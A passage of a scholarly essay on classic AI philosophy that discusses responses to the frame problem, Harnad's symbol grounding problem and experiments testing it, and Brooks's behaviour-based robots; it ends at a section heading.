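Wheeler doubts that this helps with relevance. If the agent has to judge when to use each shortcut, it faces the frame problem in making that judgment. If it applies them everywhere, it will ignore a lot, but there is no reason to expect that what it ignores will be irrelevant. Dennett's robot R1 considered very little, and it failed to realize that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

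Sperber and Wilson (1996) give a better version of the idea in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. They deny that anyone uses all the relevant evidence. For example, someone planning dinner for Granny buys veal shanks because he remembers that she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant known for its osso bucco. He doesn't recall her remark that good veal is no longer available. They define information as more relevant the greater its effect on one's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. A lottery player learns more from "you have won $500" than from "you have won $10, $500 or $1,000". A roundabout sentence that is logically equivalent to the first has the same effect but is less relevant because it takes more effort to process.

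This gives them an answer to Fodor's fridgeons. Learning that the refrigerator is on lets us infer a new fact about every particle, that it is a fridgeon, but nothing further follows from these facts. If we learn that some food is refrigerated, we can infer that it will keep longer, which has further consequences. Concepts like *refrigerated* are worth having because they belong to a theory of how things work.

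Calculating effect and effort for every item would be as hopeless as R2D1's list. Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind instead starts with whatever is easiest to notice and remember, puts more effort into lines of thought that are producing results, and drops those that aren't. They concede that the easiest thing to think of would almost never be relevant if ease and relevance were unconnected. In people, evolution and learning have connected them, so we notice sudden noises and approaching objects, and seeing a snake brings to mind what we know about snakes.

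Sperber and Wilson's reply goes furthest of these toward answering both questions, but its answer about relevance depends on a memory that is already well organized, and they say they have no theory of memory of their own. If a robot's designer filed its knowledge alphabetically, the facts it could retrieve most easily would be the wrong ones.

### A global workspace

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, think that Dennett's story has misled people. They call the robot's design absurd because it goes through a long list one item at a time and won't stop until it reaches the end. A large store of knowledge can be searched quickly. For example, in a sorted tree, where each comparison rules out half of what remains, finding one item among a billion takes about 30 comparisons.

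An index of this kind would have helped R1. Looking up "wagon" would have returned the stored fact that the bomb was on it, from which R1 could easily have drawn the conclusion it missed. But it would also have returned irrelevant facts, such as the number of wheels. R1 would still have had to choose among everything it knew about wagons, a much smaller version of the same task. An index also doesn't help a robot that doesn't know what to look up. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but it can't work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to a problem.

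Shanahan and Baars therefore propose that no central process should have to search for relevant knowledge. In Baars's *global workspace* theory, many specialist processes run at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The system broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists, which may trigger new responses. When a person sees an elephant in an inkblot, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes has detected one, without a central process first testing whether the blot is a face or a butterfly. In a robot designed this way, the plan to pull out the wagon would reach every specialist at once, and the one that handles bombs could respond while the one that handles wall colors did nothing.

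Shanahan and Baars test their idea on analogy, which Fodor regarded as the hardest case because it connects subjects nobody had thought were related. Several existing programs search a memory of stored situations for one that resembles the present one. In one of these, ARCS, part of the work on an ordinary serial computer grows with the square of the number of stored situations, so doubling the memory quadruples that part. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS gives their case only modest support. Another program, MAC/FAC (for "many are called, few are chosen"), uses a separate matcher for each stored situation. A quick, rough comparison selects a few candidates, and a more careful one chooses among them. With enough processors running in parallel, the time for the rough comparison doesn't grow with the size of the memory.

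That is a convincing answer to Fodor's objection about the amount of computation, provided the brain has enough hardware, which its roughly 100 billion neurons seem to supply. Brain imaging also gives the theory some support. In one experiment, words activated only the visual areas concerned with words when people saw them without awareness, but activated widespread regions of the brain when people saw them consciously. This is evidence that the brain broadcasts information, but it doesn't explain how the brain selects what to broadcast.

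Shanahan and Baars suggest that each specialist could rate its own relevance and the highest rating could win. No process would then have to list what is irrelevant, so the robot wouldn't fail the way R2D1 did. It is also easier to design a bomb specialist that makes rough judgments about bombs than a single procedure that judges everything. But the ratings have to be comparable, so that the bomb specialist's is higher when the robot is about to pull the wagon and the wheel specialist's is higher when a wheel is coming off. They also have to be right in situations that nobody planned for. Shanahan and Baars conclude that the frame problem "is dissolved", but they don't explain where such ratings would come from. If a programmer writes them, the robot again depends on the programmer's foresight, as it did with scripts.

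## Harnad's symbol grounding problem and his proposed solution

Dennett's robots depended on their designers to foresee what would be relevant. Designers also supply something more basic, the connection between a token such as BOMB and actual bombs. Harnad asked how a machine could have that connection without a person making it, and he outlined a design that might achieve this.

### Eight criteria for a symbol system

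Harnad thought that "symbolic" was in danger of becoming a loose metaphor, so he began by defining it. Drawing on Newell, Fodor, Pylyshyn and the founders of the theory of computation, he gave eight criteria that a symbol system must meet:

1. It has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. It manipulates the tokens by explicit rules.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
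4. The rules respond only to the tokens' shapes, not to their meanings.
5. Manipulation consists of combining and recombining tokens according to the rules.
6. Some tokens are basic.
7. Basic tokens combine into composite strings.
8. People can systematically interpret the whole system, rules included, as meaning something.

The kettle program meets all eight criteria. KETTLE is a basic token, (ON KETTLE STOVE) is a composite string, the program stores its rule as another string, and a reader can interpret the whole system as describing a kitchen. Paul Kube suggested to Harnad that criteria 2 and 3 might be too strict because they could exclude some Turing machines, presumably those with rules built into the hardware.

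Criterion 8 requires only that an interpretation be possible, so a system can meet all eight criteria even if its meaning is entirely derived.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad imagines an English speaker who has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each character she looks up leads only to more characters, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. He thinks learning the language this way would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar position. But the cryptologists could use word frequencies and guesses about what an ancient people would have written about, and they already knew a language and a good deal about the world.

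Now suppose she has to learn Chinese as her *first* language from the same dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, even with access to all of Chinese literature. In his view, a mind that consisted only of symbols would be in this position.

In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) argued that even if we could prove that only one interpretation fitted a set of symbols, a person would still have to supply it. Someone who agrees with Winograd that a concept's meaning depends on its connections with other concepts might hope that a large enough dictionary would fit only one interpretation, but by Harnad's argument this would not ground the symbols.

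Harnad (1995), in *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*, added that people's own thoughts can't get their meaning from an interpreter. If the interpreter's mind were also just a symbol system, its symbols would need another interpreter, and so on. This is a good argument that some meaning doesn't depend on interpretation. It doesn't show that what symbol systems lack is contact with the world through the senses, and Harnad describes that part of his view as a bet.

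### Why a camera is not enough

Fodor had replied to Searle that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs. According to Harnad, many supporters of symbolic AI assumed that engineers could finish the symbol system first and connect it to the world later by adding cameras and arms.

Harnad objects that this leaves most of the work undone. A camera attached to the kettle program would deliver a grid of brightness values. Something would still have to work out which grids show a kettle, although kettles come in many shapes and may be half hidden behind a saucepan. The line (ON KETTLE STOVE) doesn't help with this. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2002), in *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis*, describe how modelers often postpone the problem by giving a word such as "John" a meaning such as "the-boy-with-blue-eyes", which is just another string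 of symbols.

Searle's answer to the robot reply, that a camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, is therefore a reasonable objection to this kind of robot. Harnad proposed building the machine in the opposite order, starting with the senses.

### From images to names

Harnad distinguishes between people's ability to *discriminate* what they see and their ability to *identify* it. Discriminating means judging whether two things are the same and, if not, how much they differ. Identifying means giving the same response, usually a name, to everything in a category. Someone can see that two animals differ without knowing what either is.

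To discriminate between objects, the system needs *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. The system compares two horses by laying one copy over the other and measuring the mismatch, which doesn't require an inner observer to look at them.

Copies are not enough to identify a horse, because there are too many possible horse shapes and they blend into the shapes of mules and donkeys. The system therefore needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things it might confuse with them. These features depend on the alternatives. Having four legs distinguishes a horse from an ostrich but not from a mule. Harnad thinks that some feature detectors are innate but that people learn most of them, because evolution could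 hardly have provided one for every category people would need.

The system then attaches an arbitrary name, such as "horse", to whatever the detector picks out. Harnad doesn't think the name means anything yet. A device that only produces "horse" when it sees horses has what he calls "an inert taxonomy". Its names become symbols when it can combine them into statements about what belongs to which category, as in his best-known example:

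```
images of horses          →  horse detector   →  "horse"
images of striped things  →  stripe detector  →  "stripes"

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"
```

A person who has learned the names "horse" and "stripes" from experience, but has never seen a zebra, can learn the name "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". When she sees a zebra, her detectors for horses and stripes both respond, so both names apply and she can identify the animal. Harnad says that "zebra" *inherits* its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". He holds that some names must be basic, though not necessarily these two.

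The word "horse" is still arbitrary in such a system, and "G7" would do as well. But nobody could reinterpret "horse" as the number 12, as they could with KETTLE, without ignoring that the system produces the word when horses appear. The rules for combining symbols and the detectors both constrain how the system uses the name. Harnad accepts that a system with this additional constraint might no longer count as a symbol system by his own eight criteria.

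In Harnad's description of a zebra as "horse" & "stripes", the "&" has to mean that the stripes are *on* the horse, because the detectors for horses and stripes would also both respond to a brown horse in front of a striped fence. The system also needs logical words such as "not" and "all", which have no obvious sensory features. In a reply to David Touretzky, Harnad conceded that his idea of combining names was vague and needed more analysis.

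### What neural networks contribute

Harnad's design needs a way to find the features that distinguish one category from another, and he suggested neural networks. A network would receive the sensory copies, assign each one a name and adjust its weights when the name was wrong, until it relied on features that produced the right names. The symbol system would then combine the names. He thought each part would make up for the other's main weakness, since symbol systems lacked a connection to objects and the networks of his day couldn't combine names systematically.

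Some philosophers and psychologists doubted that the necessary features exist, arguing that all the images of horses have nothing in common. Harnad replied that people do identify horses by sight, so the images must contain something that makes this possible, and that nobody had yet searched for it properly. Pattern-learning algorithms were fairly new when he wrote this. Neural networks now routinely identify animals in photographs, which supports his claim about horses. He allowed that people might learn more abstract categories through descriptions instead.

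In 1993 Harnad called neural networks a placeholder for any mechanism that could learn the features. He also agreed with two of his critics, Christiansen and Chater, that a network is not grounded if its input consists of symbols that people have to interpret. Its input has to come from real objects through sensors.

### The Total Turing Test

A machine passes the usual Turing Test if its written conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Harnad likens this to being a convincing pen pal for life. Because the test involves only symbols, he proposed a *Total Turing Test*, in which the machine must also do everything people can do with the things its words refer to. For example, it would have to recognize a cat, pick it up and describe it as well as a person could.

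Harnad rejected a stricter test that would also require the machine to be indistinguishable from a person in its brain activity because, like Searle's appeal to the brain's causal powers, it doesn't distinguish the properties that matter for having a mind from those that presumably don't, such as the brain's specific gravity. He also said that if a robot passed the Total Turing Test without any internal symbols, he would accept that minds don't need them.

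Passing the test would not prove that the robot's words mean anything to it. Harnad repeatedly distinguished grounding from meaning, and thought it logically possible for a grounded system to have no meanings of its own, or for an ungrounded one to have them. Grounding ensures only that the connection between CAT and cats no longer depends on an interpreter, since the robot will go on picking out cats even if nobody reads its symbols. This claim is much weaker than the one Searle's opponents wanted to make, but easier to test.

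Harnad also limited the problem to models of the mind. An automated dictionary, for example, can be useful even if its symbols mean something only to the people who consult it, so its programmers have no reason to ground them. He suggested, though, that grounding might improve the performance of some practical systems, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### Networks that learn a name from a description

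According to the zebra example, a system that has learned some names through its senses should be able to learn others from descriptions alone. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested this with ten small neural networks in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*. Each network had a "retina" of 49 input units, which received pictures of 50 by 50 pixels. Six more input units stood for the names "circle", "ellipse", "square", "rectangle", "symmetric" and "asymmetric". All the input units fed into five hidden units, which fed into an output layer laid out like the input.

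In the first stage of training, the networks received 256 pictures, 64 of each shape in various sizes and positions, and learned to respond to each with the largest version of the same shape. In the second stage, they also learned to give the shape's name. In the third, they received only pairs of names, such as "circle" with "symmetric" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric", and learned to reproduce them.

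The researchers then presented the pictures without any names. No network had received a picture together with "symmetric" or "asymmetric", but the trained networks gave the right name 92% of the time. Control networks that had skipped the second stage, and so had never learned the names of the shapes, were right 63% of the time. Eight of the ten trained networks and three of the controls passed the researchers' test of being right at least half the time for every shape.

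The controls did only a little better than chance, since guessing between two names would be right about half the time. Some of that small advantage may have come from the shapes themselves. After the first stage, the hidden activity for circles was already closer to that for squares than to that for ellipses or rectangles, so the networks had partly separated the symmetric shapes from the others before learning any names.

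In a second experiment, networks learned the names of horses, turtles, stripes and spots from pictures, then learned "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", and "sportoise" from "turtle" and "spots". They named pictures of the new animals correctly 83% of the time, and eight of the ten networks passed. Cangelosi and colleagues report only 7% for the control networks, none of which passed. That figure doesn't match their results for the individual controls, which average about 36%, still much lower than 83%. Four of the controls named every zebra correctly and no sportoises, as they would have if they had always answered "zebra".

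Cangelosi and colleagues call their model a "toy", and it also falls short of Harnad's own standard. Its retina was a set of numbers calculated from computer-drawn pictures, so no light from a real circle reached the networks. The experiments provide evidence that a new name can become connected to images through names the network has already learned, but they don't show that the original names were connected to anything outside the computer.

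Cangelosi and colleagues describe a related simulation that measured how useful such descriptions are. Simulated foragers first learned by trial and error to eat mushrooms with one feature and to mark the location of those with another. They then had to learn to return to mushrooms with both features. Some learned this from the mushrooms' features, and others only from hearing the calls for "eat" and "mark". Those that relied on the calls returned correctly to 55 mushrooms, compared with 44 for the others. When the two groups competed to reproduce, the group that relied on the calls took over the population in fewer than ten generations. But they could use the calls only because they had already learned by trial and error what to eat and mark.

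### How few words can ground a dictionary

If people can learn most words from descriptions, how many must they learn in some other way? *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), an early study of this question, treats a word's meaning as something like a rule for picking out what the word refers to. It assumes that readers already know some of these rules and examines how definitions can supply the rest.

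A small invented dictionary illustrates the method. Ignoring words such as "not", it has seven entries:

```
big: large          animal: creature        horse: large animal
large: big          creature: animal        pony: small horse
small: not large
```

A reader who knows none of these words can't learn "big" or "large", because each is defined only by the other. The same is true of "animal" and "creature". If she already knows "large" and "animal", she can learn "big", "small", "creature" and "horse" from their definitions, and then "pony". A *grounding set* is a set of words from which a reader can learn all the others in this way. It must contain at least one word from every circle of definitions, so the smallest grounding set here has two words. We can remove "pony" from the dictionary, because no definition uses it, and then "horse" and "small", which only the definition of "pony"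 used. The four words that remain are the dictionary's *kernel*.

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, did this for four English dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Words analyzed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

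The smallest sets contain about 1.3% to 1.5% of the words. Computing them is so hard that the figures for the two largest dictionaries are only close to the minimum. Each dictionary also has a vast number of smallest sets, so no particular set of 373 words is essential.

These numbers make Harnad's proposal look more manageable, but they depend on generous simplifications. The researchers used only each word's first meaning for a given part of speech, left out words such as "if" and "not", and ignored word order. Someone who knew the 373 words might therefore still not understand many of the definitions. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) notes the restriction to first meanings and the amount of computation required, and works with graphs of sentence meaning instead.

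### Abstract words

Dictionary studies give mixed support to the picture that would suit Harnad's theory, in which a small grounding set consists of words like "horse" that people can learn by looking at examples. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) reports that people learn kernel words earlier than other words, and that kernel words are more concrete. After adjustment for the age at which people learn words, however, kernel words are more abstract than the rest.

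Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that most of the kernel is a densely connected core, whose words are on average no more concrete than words outside the kernel. In all four dictionaries, at least half of the smallest grounding set they found came from this core, and the core words in that set were less concrete than core words chosen at random.

A larger grounding set could include more concrete words, but it might still need abstract ones. If a circle of definitions contains only abstract words, every grounding set must include at least one of them, so people must learn some abstract words without relying entirely on definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think this is possible. They say a teacher can convey "glee" by pointing to people who are gleeful and people who aren't, and could even give examples of good fortune and misfortune, but they think people more likely learn such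 words from descriptions.

Harnad gave the example of a "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone tries to observe it. Nobody could verify that one exists, but we understand the description if we understand its parts. He left "goodness, truth and beauty" as an exercise for the reader. He also pointed out that people sort things into good and bad, and sentences into true and false, and that nobody has shown that they do this in a completely different way from sorting horses.

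The word "unicorn" can be grounded even though nobody has seen one, because its definition consists mostly of words for things people can perceive or do. It isn't clear that "truth" has such a definition. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, discuss a proposal by Mayo that might help. An agent would learn "victory" from what the word's uses have in common across different tasks in chess, tennis, war and love. This is more promising than looking for a visual feature that all victories share, though it requires the agent to have tasks in which winning matters.

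### Whether a detector can be wrong

A theory of meaning has to allow for error, since a person can believe that a mule is a horse. Suppose a robot says "horse" when its horse detector responds to a mule at dusk. We would call this a mistake, but if "horse" stands for whatever makes the detector respond, then for this robot the word means something like "horse, or mule at dusk", and the robot was right.

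Harnad answers with an imaginary world in which people live on mushrooms. Some are edible, and others look very similar but make people ill. People learn to call the edible ones "mushrooms" and the poisonous ones "toadstools", and they correct their detectors when they get sick or go hungry unnecessarily. A person who eats a toadstool has made a mistake even if her detector classified it as a mushroom.

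This provides a standard of error outside the detector, so even a usually reliable detector can misrepresent something. But the standard is only as precise as the consequences. If one kind of toadstool caused an illness thirty years later, nobody would get useful feedback, though we would still want to say that people who called it a mushroom were mistaken.

Harnad had earlier discussed a similar case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose that everything people had ever called "gold" was fool's gold, and they later discovered the real metal. Harnad wrote that "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. That seems plausible, but neither their detectors nor the consequences of their past choices would have distinguished real gold from fool's gold. If the word referred to real gold because that was what people were *trying* to pick out, the explanation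 relies on their thoughts already being about something.

Harnad set aside the question of what things really are and held that cognitive science needs to explain only how people sort and name them. This limit is legitimate, but it means his theory explains how people apply words to things better than it explains what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another.

### Meaning supplied by the designer

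Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals for solving the grounding problem, including Harnad's, and concluded that none had succeeded. They required a solution to meet what they called the *zero semantical commitment condition*:

- The machine must not have any meanings installed in advance.
- Nobody who already understands meanings may supply them from outside.
- The machine may have other abilities, such as computing, perceiving and moving, as long as these don't already involve meaning.

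They imagine a robot called PERC that uses Harnad's method to learn the category "quadruped animal". If its network learns from feedback, someone has chosen the examples and decided which answers are right. If the network finds groups in the data without feedback, someone has still built in a tendency to find certain kinds of groups and has to check whether the results make sense. They make the same objection to the experiments by Cangelosi and colleagues, in which people who knew what circles and squares were had supplied the correct answers.

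They also reject systems that learn by trial and error or by simulated evolution if a programmer decides what counts as success. For example, Ron Sun's program CLARION learns which actions lead to its goals, but its programmer chose the goals and the rewards.

Taddeo and Floridi are right that these experiments don't explain how the first meanings arose. But the condition is too strict as a test of whether a system's symbols now have a meaning of their own. Children learn the word "horse" from adults who already know it and correct them when they call a cow a horse, yet the word has meaning for the children too. A robot could likewise learn "cat" from a teacher and go on recognizing cats after the teacher had left, which is the kind of independence Harnad wanted.

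Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, took the question of where meanings come from more seriously than Harnad had. He noted that Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could already carry out a typed command to approach a big pyramid in the next room. But its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and programmed those meanings into the robot. Steels thought learning from labeled examples had the same fault, because people still chose the examples and the words, so the semantics were "still coming from us humans".

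His robots therefore had to invent both their words and their categories. Steels and Belpaeme argue in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* that this is useful in practice, because nobody could program in advance all the categories that robots might need on a distant planet.

In Steels's experiment, two robots look at a set of color samples. One of them, the speaker, chooses a sample and looks for a color category that fits it but none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one. It then says its word for the category, inventing one such as "wabado" or "bolima" if necessary. The other robot points to its guess, and the speaker indicates whether it is right. After a success, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used.

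Twenty agents, which took turns using the robot bodies, started with no words or color categories and reached almost total success. Their categories also became more alike. Agents that only practiced telling colors apart, without talking to one another, also succeeded at that task, but their categories varied much more.

Steels concluded that the agents had created their own meanings. Nobody had told them what "wabado" meant, so the objection that people supplied the words and the correct answers doesn't apply. The experiment would probably still fail Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because the researchers designed the game and decided what counted as success, as Sun had done for CLARION. Steels could reply that a creature needs some task before any distinction can matter to it. In people, the earliest tasks presumably came from natural selection, a process that involves no understanding.

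Harnad was not satisfied either, but for a different reason. In *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the color experiments, he wrote that they had the right components "put together wrongly". He argued that colors are not typical of categories, and that language is more than naming. The robots in the color game could agree on a word for a color, but they couldn't combine their words to describe something another robot had never seen, as "horse" and "stripes" can describe a zebra.

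## Whether the three arguments find the same fault

Searle, Dennett and Harnad all criticized programs whose symbols and rules people had written by hand. Hand design was only part of what Dennett and Harnad objected to, and Searle didn't object to it at all.

### Does it matter who wrote the representations?

Searle meant his argument to cover every program, even a simulated brain, which contains no hand-written knowledge about restaurants. If he is right, replacing hand-designed representations with learned ones makes no difference to whether the machine understands, as long as the result is still a program.

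Dennett's objection to scripts depends on the designer, since a system that could learn from its own errors would not have to wait for her to fix them. But he also thought that whether an agent learned a fact or started out with it mattered less than people supposed. Either way, the agent needs the fact in a form it can use. R1D1's perfect probabilities would have been just as useless if the robot had learned them from long experience with wagons.

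Harnad objected that a program's symbols get their meaning from the people who interpret them. He thought people learn most of their categories but allowed that some feature detectors might be innate. A detector that an engineer wrote by hand would be much like an innate one, since it would connect "horse" to horses without anyone interpreting the symbols. Harnad's argument for learning is therefore the practical one that nobody could write a detector for every category in advance. Learning alone wouldn't answer his objection either, because a network can learn from symbols that only people can interpret.

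The three arguments appear to find separate faults. Suppose an engineer repairs R1D1 one fault at a time. The robot stores the line (ON BOMB WAGON), which a person typed in, so BOMB is connected to bombs only through the typist. The engineer adds a camera and a detector that produces BOMB when a bomb is in view. This partly answers Harnad's complaint, but R1D1 is still proving theorems about the walls when the bomb explodes. She then makes it consider the bomb first, and it saves the battery. Searle would say that it still understands nothing, because a man could carry out the improved program by hand. If she had made only the second repair, the robot would still have saved its battery by using the typed line.

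Dennett would have seen the frame problem and symbol grounding as less separate. In his example of the child and the cookie jar, an idea can mean *pain* only if it affects other ideas as a thought of pain should. By this standard, if the symbol BOMB never affects R1D1's plans as a thought of a bomb should, it doesn't fully mean "bomb", even if a camera links it to real bombs. Solving the frame problem would be part of giving the symbol its meaning. Harnad connected the two problems in the opposite direction.

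### The frame problem as a symptom

By 1993, the philosopher Jaap van Brakel had published an open-ended list of ten problems related to the frame problem in a discussion in the journal *Psycoloquy*, including the persistence, inertia, planning and relevance problems. He thought the frame problem was a special case of the problem of describing the world completely, while Fetzer thought it was a special case of induction. Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, proposed that it was a symptom of ungrounded symbols.

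According to Harnad, we say that a program understands a situation when its stored sentences make sense to us as facts about that situation and it draws the conclusions that we would draw. Then, in a case nobody had tested, it does something that no one who understood the situation would do. His example is a program that seems to know a great deal about a room but behaves as if everything in the room ceased to exist when someone left. Harnad thinks this is worse than a gap in the program's knowledge, which one more fact could fill, because it undermines our whole interpretation of what the program was doing.

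Harnad attributes the surprise to how little the program had dealt with. Far more theories would fit a single billiard shot than would fit every possible collision between two bodies. Similarly, a "toy" program's behavior so far fits many interpretations, and we choose a rich one that uses words like "knows" and "thinks". In his view, a frame problem arises whenever we find that we have been reading too much into such a system.

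Suppose someone takes the kettle off the stove, and an hour later the user of the kettle program deletes the line (ON KETTLE STOVE). The line (HOT KETTLE) is still there, and it now seems false because the kettle is cold. But if HOT means "is even" and KETTLE means 12, the line is still true, and nothing in the program determines which reading is correct.

Harnad doubted the optimistic view that a program given enough sentences would make only the mistakes that people also make, because only formal rules would constrain its symbols, however many sentences it had.

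This account explains convincingly why the failures look so bizarre to observers, but less convincingly why they happen. R1 loses its battery even if nobody has credited it with a belief. The comparison with billiards concerns how much data a system has handled, not whether the data came through sensors. A robot that had learned about kettles from cameras in three kitchens would also have seen very little, and its owners could easily overestimate what it knew.

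### Four cases

The frame problem may not be only a symptom of missing grounding, since some ungrounded systems appear to avoid it and some grounded ones appear to have it.

Rodney Brooks led a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that built mobile robots. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a vision program that makes a robot follow moving objects. One routine tracks a moving blob in the camera image but often loses it. Another detects motion but produces many false signals, especially when the robot itself is moving. By switching between them, the robot follows its target reliably, but it will follow anything that moves. Brooks's group saw it chase a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a mug that someone was moving by hand.

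| | Copes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ungrounded** | A logic program with Reiter's axioms correctly tracks objects that people paint and move | A program treats the contents of a room as gone when someone leaves |
| **Grounded** | A person makes a midnight snack | A robot follows whatever moves, whether or not it matters |

The logic program handles the narrow frame problem without grounded symbols. Reiter's axioms don't need cameras and would work equally well if nobody knew what the symbols stood for. Harnad grants that formal systems do very well with arithmetic. He could fairly reply that the logic program copes only because a programmer chose a few properties for it to track, and that it would fail as soon as something else mattered. In 1993 nobody could point to an ungrounded program that solved the wide frame problem.

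The robot is a more doubtful exception. Its internal signals are connected to the flamingo without an interpreter, which is the minimum grounding requires. But it can't name or describe a flamingo, so it falls far short of Harnad's Total Turing Test, and by that standard no robot of the time was grounded. A robot that passed would presumably also notice what mattered about as often as people do, since otherwise we could tell it apart from a person. Under that standard, the claim that grounded systems escape the frame problem is true almost by definition and no longer identifies grounding as the cause.

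People are a better test, because nobody doubts that their words are grounded. Dennett mentions the man who lights a match to look into a fuel tank. The man knows what matches and fuel are but fails to connect them in time. Harnad had set aside the frame problems that people also have, but these are evidence that grounding is not enough to bring the right knowledge to mind. Grounding may still be necessary, and Harnad's paper gives some reason to think so, but every program he could have examined was small as well as ungrounded, and either could have caused the failures.

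### Evidence against AI, or a discovery by AI

Dennett expected AI's opponents, and he named Dreyfus and Searle, to say that the field had failed because of the frame problem. He thought AI deserved credit for discovering it, because the frame problem is "everyone's problem". Anyone who thinks that minds are physical, and that it must be possible to explain how they use what they know, has to face it. Dualists, who hold that the mind isn't physical, avoid it only by declining to say how thinking works.

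Dreyfus treated the difficulty as evidence against AI. When he evaluated Newell and Simon's work in 1963, he decided that they were basing a research program on an old philosophical tradition in which reasoning is calculation with inner representations. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Minsky expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to supply common sense. Dreyfus thought the difficulty of determining which facts were relevant was a sign that "something was seriously wrong with the whole approach". He followed the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that the fact that a hammer is for hammering leaves out its relation to nails, to building things and to the skill of using it.

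Dreyfus also held that the frame problem doesn't arise for people, so they don't need to solve it. A teacher in a familiar classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners and attends to the marks on the blackboard. When the room gets too warm, the windows "solicit" her to open them. Experience has already changed how the room looks to her, so she doesn't search through her beliefs about it for the relevant ones.

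This describes being at home somewhere well, but it doesn't explain how a brain makes the windows stand out rather than the dust. Dennett complained about philosophers who explain a magician's trick by saying that he only *appears* to saw the lady in half, and who leave others to explain how he does it. McCarthy agreed in his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* that a theorist of mind has to think about actual mechanisms, though he didn't think philosophers had to write programs. Even Wheeler, who shares Dreyfus's admiration for Heidegger, calls the proposal "radically incomplete" until someone describes a machine that could work this way.

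Dennett was right that any physical theory of intelligence has to solve the frame problem, but people can make a snack without trouble and the programs of the period couldn't have. Dennett himself noted that an early version of the robot Shakey could work through all its frame axioms only because its world was so bare. Dreyfus had good reason to doubt that a store of written sentences would solve the problem.

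### Robots without a central description of the world

Brooks blamed the frame problem on symbol systems, in which a program can't assume anything that nobody has explicitly stated. Under his alternative, the *physical grounding hypothesis*, engineers must ground an intelligent system's representations in the physical world through sensors and motors, not typed input and output. Harnad would have agreed with much of this, but he wanted symbols on top of the sensory machinery, whereas Brooks had found that the need for traditional symbols soon faded. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

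Traditional robots had one part that built a description of the world, another that used it to plan, and a third that carried out the plan. No part could produce behavior alone. In Brooks's *subsumption architecture*, each layer connects sensors to motors and does something useful without the layers above it. Engineers build and debug the lowest layer, then add the next one without changing the first.

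The layers consist of simple machines with a few states and timers that send one another messages along wires. A higher layer can take control by tapping into a lower layer's wire. It can *inhibit* the wire, which blocks any message on it, or *suppress* it, which blocks the original message and substitutes the higher layer's own. The effect lasts for two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds in most of the robots, so the higher layer must keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer takes over again.

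Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three such layers:

1. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, and added up the pushes. For example, a chair one meter ahead would push Allen backward four times as hard as a wall two meters to its left would push it to the right. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then hurry away.
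2. The next layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the pushes, so that Allen wandered around without hitting anything.
3. The top layer looked for distant places and headed for them. The lower layers kept turning Allen aside to avoid obstacles, so this layer measured how far the robot had actually traveled and corrected its heading.

Another robot, Herbert, went into people's offices and collected empty soda cans from their desks. The modules that produced its behavior sent one another no messages. The laser system lined the robot up with a can, and the arm started moving when its own sensors detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so if a person handed Herbert a can, it would take the can and pull back its arm as usual. Herbert stored no expectations about what would happen next,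 so it had none to revise when something else happened.

These robots did have some representations. Toto built a map by assigning a small group of machines to each landmark it found and linking the groups for neighboring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from the destination through the links and guided the robot there. No central program read the map. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its main title with one of Brooks's papers, quotes his later complaint that critics had misunderstood him. He rejected AI's traditional representations and explicit representations of goals, but he accepted partial models of the world.

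People had still designed every layer. They no longer wrote down facts about soda cans, but they decided that Herbert should look for shapes like soda cans, and that its arm should move when its wheels stopped. Brooks said his approach had not yet solved how to automate the construction of such behaviors, or how to get more than about a dozen of them to work together. Hand design does not always mean missing grounding, because his robots' signals were directly connected to the world even though the robots depended on their designers' foresight almost as much as Schank's restaurant program did.

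### Solving the frame problem or avoiding it

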